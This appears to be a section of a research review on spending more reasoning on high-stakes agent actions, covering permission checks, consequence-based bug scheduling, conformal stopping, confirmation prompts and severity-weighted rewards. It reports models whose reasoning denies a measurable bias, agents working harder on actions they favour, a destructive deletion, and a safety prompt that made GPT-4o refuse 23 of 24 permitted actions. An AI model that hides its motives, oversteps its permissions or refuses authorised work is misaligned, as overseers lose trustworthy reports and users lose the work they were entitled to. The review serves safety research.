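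Even so, Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning levels. Most models also showed less bias in their longer reasoning traces, but Betley and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence that thinking reduces bias. Models tended to keep reasoning when their first estimate favoured the bad cause and to stop sooner when it favoured the good one, so long traces would contain more estimates favouring the bad cause even if thinking had no effect on bias. The comparison between reasoning levels is less open to this objection because the researchers set the level before the model began.

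The two findings are compatible. Raising the effort level lowered Claude's bias on average, while within single traces Claude Opus 4.7's estimates moved towards the favoured side as the reasoning went on. A developer who raises effort may therefore get fewer biased decisions overall, but some of them may have longer and more convincing justifications.

This suggests that more thinking does not reliably prevent an agent from taking a harmful action when it has some reason to prefer that action, such as finishing its assigned task. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A model that decides how hard to work may therefore work hardest on the action it prefers, whether or not that action is allowed.

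Someone who reviews the reasoning may not catch the problem either. In the donation task, Claude often denied in its reasoning the influence that the researchers could measure by comparing many runs. A plain instruction sometimes helped. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different AI models, they favoured some labels over others. Telling them to rate fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

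An agent's permissions are easier to check than its motives. Before the agent spends money from an account or deletes a storage volume, the harness can compare the action with a list of what the user has authorised. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasoning is.

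## Can thinking be allocated by consequence?

A permission check can stop a dangerous action at the last moment. A developer could also respond to high stakes by giving the task more computation from the start. He et al. built a scheduler that does this for software bugs. Their experiments are the most direct test of the idea so far, but they mostly allocated stronger systems or repeated attempts rather than longer thinking.

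### Ranking bugs by consequence

The scheduler takes a batch of bug reports and a fixed budget. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each report and any file paths it mentions, without seeing the official fix, and predicts a consequence grade from 0 to 2. The scheduler starts every bug on a low-compute tier, then moves bugs to a high-compute tier, highest predicted grade first, until the budget runs out. The scheduler leaves out marginal gain, the other factor in the priority rule, because He and colleagues could not predict it.

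The test used the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite and stored results from 16 public systems. The four systems that fixed the fewest bugs formed the cheap tier, and the four that fixed the most formed the premium tier. Each method could upgrade 75 bugs to the premium tier. Weighted loss is the sum of the failures, each multiplied by its grade.

| How the method chose the 75 bugs | Grade 2 bugs fixed | All bugs fixed | Weighted loss |
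|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difficulty | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268.25 |
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231.20 |
| Difficulty predicted from the report | 29.0% | 18.1% | 224.00 |
| Consequence predicted from the report | 51.1% | 18.4% | 209.75 |
| Consequence graded with the fix in view | 58.5% | 18.7% | 205.75 |

Compared with random upgrades, the scheduler fixed about 14 more of the 44 most serious bugs and about 13 fewer of the rest, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

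He and colleagues' headline result is a 21.8% reduction in weighted loss relative to ranking bugs by measured difficulty, which is a very weak baseline. That ranking spent all 75 upgrades on the 76 bugs that none of the 16 systems fixed, so its results were the same as with no upgrades. This is the extreme case of the −0.78 correlation between difficulty and gain. The scheduler reduced the loss by 9% relative to random upgrades and by 6% relative to ranking by predicted difficulty. Its advantage grows when serious errors count for more. If a grade 2 failure counts five times as much as a grade 1 failure, the scheduler's loss is 19% lower than with random upgrades.

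The result was weaker on a second set of 140 database bugs, where the scheduler's loss was only 3% lower than with random upgrades. When a DeepSeek model supplied the consequence grades, the scheduler did no better than chance. DeepSeek gave most of the bugs the top grade, and a scheduler can't gain much by ranking tasks with the same grade.

### When the predicted consequence is wrong

The predictor marked 84 bugs as grade 2, of which 39 were grade 2 and 45 were grade 1, for a precision of 0.46. It missed five serious bugs but rated them all grade 1, not cosmetic. Overrating a bug does fairly little harm because it wastes some computation, whereas underrating one may let a harmful error through.

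The small model that predicted the grades also produced the reference grades, with the fix in view, so the two sets were likely to agree. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the grades instead, the share of serious bugs fixed fell from 51.1% to 36.9%. The lower share is still well above random, but the drop suggests that part of the main result comes from using one model as both predictor and judge.

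The bug report also leaves out where the software runs. When He and colleagues had models rate the same bugs for a hobby project and for a safety-critical control system, the top-rated quarters overlapped by only 36% or 52%, depending on the model. Once the researchers declared the setting, ranking by consequence beat random upgrades every time, by 6% to 11%. A developer therefore has to specify the deployment setting, since the scheduler can't infer it from the request.

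Even that would not have been enough for PocketOS, where the task was routine and only one step was disastrous. A harness would have to judge the stakes of each action rather than of the whole task. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. A harness could request longer thinking whenever an agent proposes to use a tool marked destructive. But the marks are only advisory, and a general tool for running commands can be used for both harmless and disastrous actions.

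Anyone who can write a bug report could also mislead a predictor on purpose, by describing a trivial fault as a security emergency to get more computation or by making a dangerous change sound cosmetic. He and colleagues didn't test this. One possible defence is to separate the user's request from text that the agent picked up elsewhere. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a trained controller that compares each proposed action with a refusal or another alternative before the action runs.

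### More attempts instead of longer thinking

Because the premium tier consisted of better systems, the main experiment can't show that extra computation alone would help. He and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, keeping its prompt and thinking budget fixed. Each method gave some bugs eight independent attempts and the others one. Eight attempts solved 37.0% of the bugs, and one attempt solved 14.2%. Allocating the extra attempts by predicted consequence reduced weighted loss by 18.6% compared with allocating them by difficulty, and by about 10% compared with allocating them at random.

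A bug counted as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded, which assumes someone can identify the successful one. The paper's main text defines success as passing the bug's tests, but its detailed results rely on verdicts from a Claude model. With a stricter DeepSeek judge, the reduction compared with allocating by difficulty was 8.7%.

Picking the best of several attempts is harder than judging a single one. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a piece of work is correct. When one of these models was 80–90% confident in a response, the response was right 92% of the time. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of 32 responses, accuracy in the same confidence range fell to 78%, because choosing the highest score also favours responses the model overrates.

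The test allocated attempts instead of thinking because larger thinking budgets had not consistently improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. For DeepSeek-R1, raising the token limit from 4,096 to 24,000 increased the number of bugs solved from one to seven out of 80, and none of the seven was a grade 2 bug. A scheduler that gave these models longer thinking on serious bugs would therefore have gained almost nothing.

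An agent can't make eight attempts at an irreversible deletion. It could independently decide eight times whether to go ahead, and run the command only if every decision is yes. That might catch an occasional lapse, but it wouldn't help if all eight decisions relied on the same wrong note about which database the agent was using. He et al. didn't test this.

### When difficulty is the better guide

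Ranking by consequence works best when some errors do much more harm than others, the premium tier helps, and harder tasks don't already gain the most from it. He et al. checked three sets of tasks outside software repair where at least one of these conditions fails.

| Tasks | Success, cheap tier to premium | Correlation of difficulty with gain | Best guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (questions to turn into database queries) | 44.0% to 53.3% | +0.06 | None beat random clearly |
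| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | 66.2% to 64.2% | +0.01 | None |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.3% to 82.3% | +0.26 | Difficulty |

Only three of the 150 BIRD questions had grade 2, so there was little to rank. On FinQA, the premium model was no better than the cheap one. On MATH, allocating by consequence outperformed allocating by difficulty only when the stakes varied about thirtyfold.

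They also ran the scheduler once on a live stream of 300 FinQA and MATH questions, to which they had assigned stakes of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Compared with random upgrades, ranking by difficulty reduced the weighted loss by 32.7% and ranking by consequence reduced it by 18.8%. They had expected ranking by difficulty to do better because of the MATH problems, but the result is still surprising because the stakes varied a thousandfold, far beyond the point where consequence had overtaken difficulty on MATH. With only one run, though, much of the result could be due to chance. Nobody has yet run the scheduler live on the software tasks where it did best.

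### Setting a tolerance for error

A scheduler needs a list of tasks to rank. A developer could instead choose how many errors are acceptable and use that to determine when the model stops thinking. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring the model's confidence in its current answer at regular points in its reasoning. The model stops when its confidence reaches an upper threshold, or when it falls below a lower threshold, which suggests that the model probably won't solve the problem. The lower threshold rises as the reasoning gets longer.

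The user chooses a tolerance ε, such as 5%. The method then tries out thresholds on a small set of questions with known answers and selects the ones that use the least thinking while meeting the condition

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

R is the average loss, where the loss is 1 if the model stops because it is confident but its answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The small constant δ is the chance that the selected thresholds fail to meet the guarantee because the questions were unrepresentative. To allow for this, the method increases the measured error rate by a correction that is larger when there are fewer questions.

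Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,011 AIME problems with Qwen3-8B. They set the thresholds on 50 problems and repeated this for 40 random splits. The error rate often exceeded the tolerance without the correction but stayed below it with the correction. The correction also worked when they set thresholds on maths problems and tested on science questions, or the reverse. The lower threshold was less reliable when the test problems needed longer reasoning than the ones used to set it.

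A tolerance limits the average error rate and treats all errors alike. If an agent takes 1,000 steps at a tolerance of 1%, the method permits ten errors, and all ten could be wrong deletions. A developer could set a separate, stricter tolerance for deletions, but would need many more examples to verify it. Being 95% sure that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 examples without an error, while being equally sure that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Few companies have 3,000 deletion decisions already marked right or wrong.

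The method also depends on confidence falling when the model is about to make a serious mistake. *ELICITED* (2026) tests this in models that sort emergency patients by urgency. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they wrongly judged that an urgent patient could wait than when they were right. Some other models were more confident when they made this mistake, so a confidence threshold would have let them stop thinking early on the urgent patients they misjudged.

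Zhuang and colleagues' models use a single threshold, answering immediately if they are at least 90% confident and thinking first otherwise. On a benchmark of decisions that need some calculation, such as applying a company's data-export rules, the largest model answered 39% of questions directly and got 96% of those right. On the rest, thinking raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%. A 4% error rate on direct answers may be fine for sorting support tickets but not for approving deletions, and a developer could raise the threshold for deletions without retraining the model.

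### Asking for care at named steps

A simpler approach is to tell the agent in the prompt to think carefully before dangerous steps, such as deleting data, sending money or changing permissions. This works at the level of single actions and needs no separate predictor, but the agent has to recognise each dangerous step itself. With Anthropic's suggested phrase for encouraging thinking on one turn, the harness has to recognise the step and add the phrase.

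No experiment seems to have measured how such a prompt changes thinking before irreversible steps. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested a similar prompt, which told agents to pause and get authorisation before high-stakes actions. It compared the prompt with no safety instruction and with a check that runs in the harness whenever the agent calls a tool. The check looks for missing information, confirms the state of the system, and uses a separate copy of GPT-4o to judge whether the user has authorised the action.

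The 144 simulated scenarios covered personnel records and computer infrastructure. The agent should have paused in 120 of them, and the user had clearly given permission in the other 24. Each cell gives the share of dangerous scenarios in which the agent paused, then the share of permitted ones that it completed.

| Model | No instruction | Prompt | Check at the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 79.2% | 83.3%, 4.2% | 90.0%, 91.7% |
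| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3%, 70.8% | 77.5%, 79.2% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 29.2% | 75.8%, 8.3% | 90.0%, 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 45.8% | 81.7%, 62.5% | 90.8%, 91.7% |

The prompt made every model safer, but it also made GPT-4o refuse 23 of the 24 permitted actions. GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models completed more of the permitted actions with the prompt than without it. Developers therefore can't assume an instruction that suits one model will suit another.

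The check did better on both measures for all four models. Its advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers built the scenarios around the same three problems that the check looks for. The check also depends on people deciding in advance which tools need authorisation, which is a rough grading of stakes. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian prefer to leave that decision to company policy, because a model may misjudge what is sensitive, or a persuasive message may lead it to treat a risky action as routine.

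Asking for confirmation can also be worth more than thinking. At the $33.54 an hour that Sun and colleagues used, a minute of a person's time costs 56 cents. If a wrong deletion costs $50,000 and the person would always catch it, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above about one in 90,000. Thinking can rarely bring the chance of error that low. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to emergency medicine, where a model should recommend emergency care even when an emergency is fairly unlikely if missing one is much worse than an unnecessary visit. The calculation changes if people approve requests without reading them, which becomes more likely the more requests they get.

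### Rewards that weight errors by severity

A developer might prefer a model that has learned to think longer when more is at stake, but no published method appears to train thinking length with a reward that penalizes some errors more than others. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, divides the reinforcement learning methods into those with length penalties, variants of GRPO, methods that account for difficulty, methods that choose a thinking mode, and others. Newer work still adjusts thinking length to difficulty. *ThinkWise* (2026), for example, rewards longer reasoning when a model reads an image correctly but answers wrongly, and the reward is larger on harder problems.

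Weighting errors by their consequences is an old idea in machine learning, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) recounts. Researchers held workshops on it around 2000, and Charles Elkan showed in 2001 that when errors have unequal consequences, it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Recent work applies the idea to training models' actions. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent scores −1 if it calls a risky tool before it has properly tried the safer ones. The reward depends on the risk of the action but not on how long the agent thought beforehand.

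Zhuang and colleagues' reward for reasoning comes closest. It compares the probabilities the model gives before thinking, p0, with those it gives afterwards, p1:

r = S(p1) − S(p0) − λ · max(0, n − B)

S measures how good the probabilities are, n is the number of thinking tokens, and λ is a penalty of 0.0001 for each token above a budget B of 3,072. Training the 9-billion-parameter model with this reward cut its average thinking from 2,494 tokens to 868, with almost no change in accuracy.

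They call S "decision-weighted" because it counts some errors in probability more than others. By their formula, an error near 87.5% counts about three and a half times as much as one near 50%. Under the abstention rule that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used, 87.5% is also the confidence needed to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is seven times the reward for a right one. The score therefore includes an assumption about stakes, but it is the same for every question. Multiplying the score by a consequence grade for each task would produce a severity-weighted reward, which the researchers did not try.

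Weighting rewards by stakes has little effect in ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a trainer multiplies all the rewards for a dangerous task by 1,000, the standard deviation also grows a thousandfold and the advantages stay the same. Weighting only the errors helps little. Suppose one of 16 responses deletes the wrong table and the other 15 are equally good. The bad response gets an advantage of −√15, about −3.9, whether the penalty for the mistake is one point or a million. If none of the 16 makes the mistake, as is usual for a rare error, they differ only in length, so even a tiny length penalty has its full effect and the model learns to think less. The weight matters only in groups that contain an error, where it keeps the length penalty small relative to the penalty for the error.

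*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports the same cancellation when models that read images are trained to avoid harmful answers. Its remedy is a version of GRPO that keeps the weight on harm in the advantage, together with a better calibrated measure of harm. On held-out tests, harmful responses fell from 8.9% with standard GRPO to 4.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation, but they limit advantages to between −5 and 5, which would cut off most of a thousandfold weight.

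A heavier penalty for errors may also teach a model to avoid acting when it should act. *CRS-Triage* (2026) penalized its triage model more for underrating a patient's urgency than for overrating it. Raising the ratio between the two penalties reduced the dangerous underrating but increased overrating, and the final ratio was three. The right ratio for a deletion might be in the thousands, and an agent trained that way might refuse to delete anything without thinking any longer than before.
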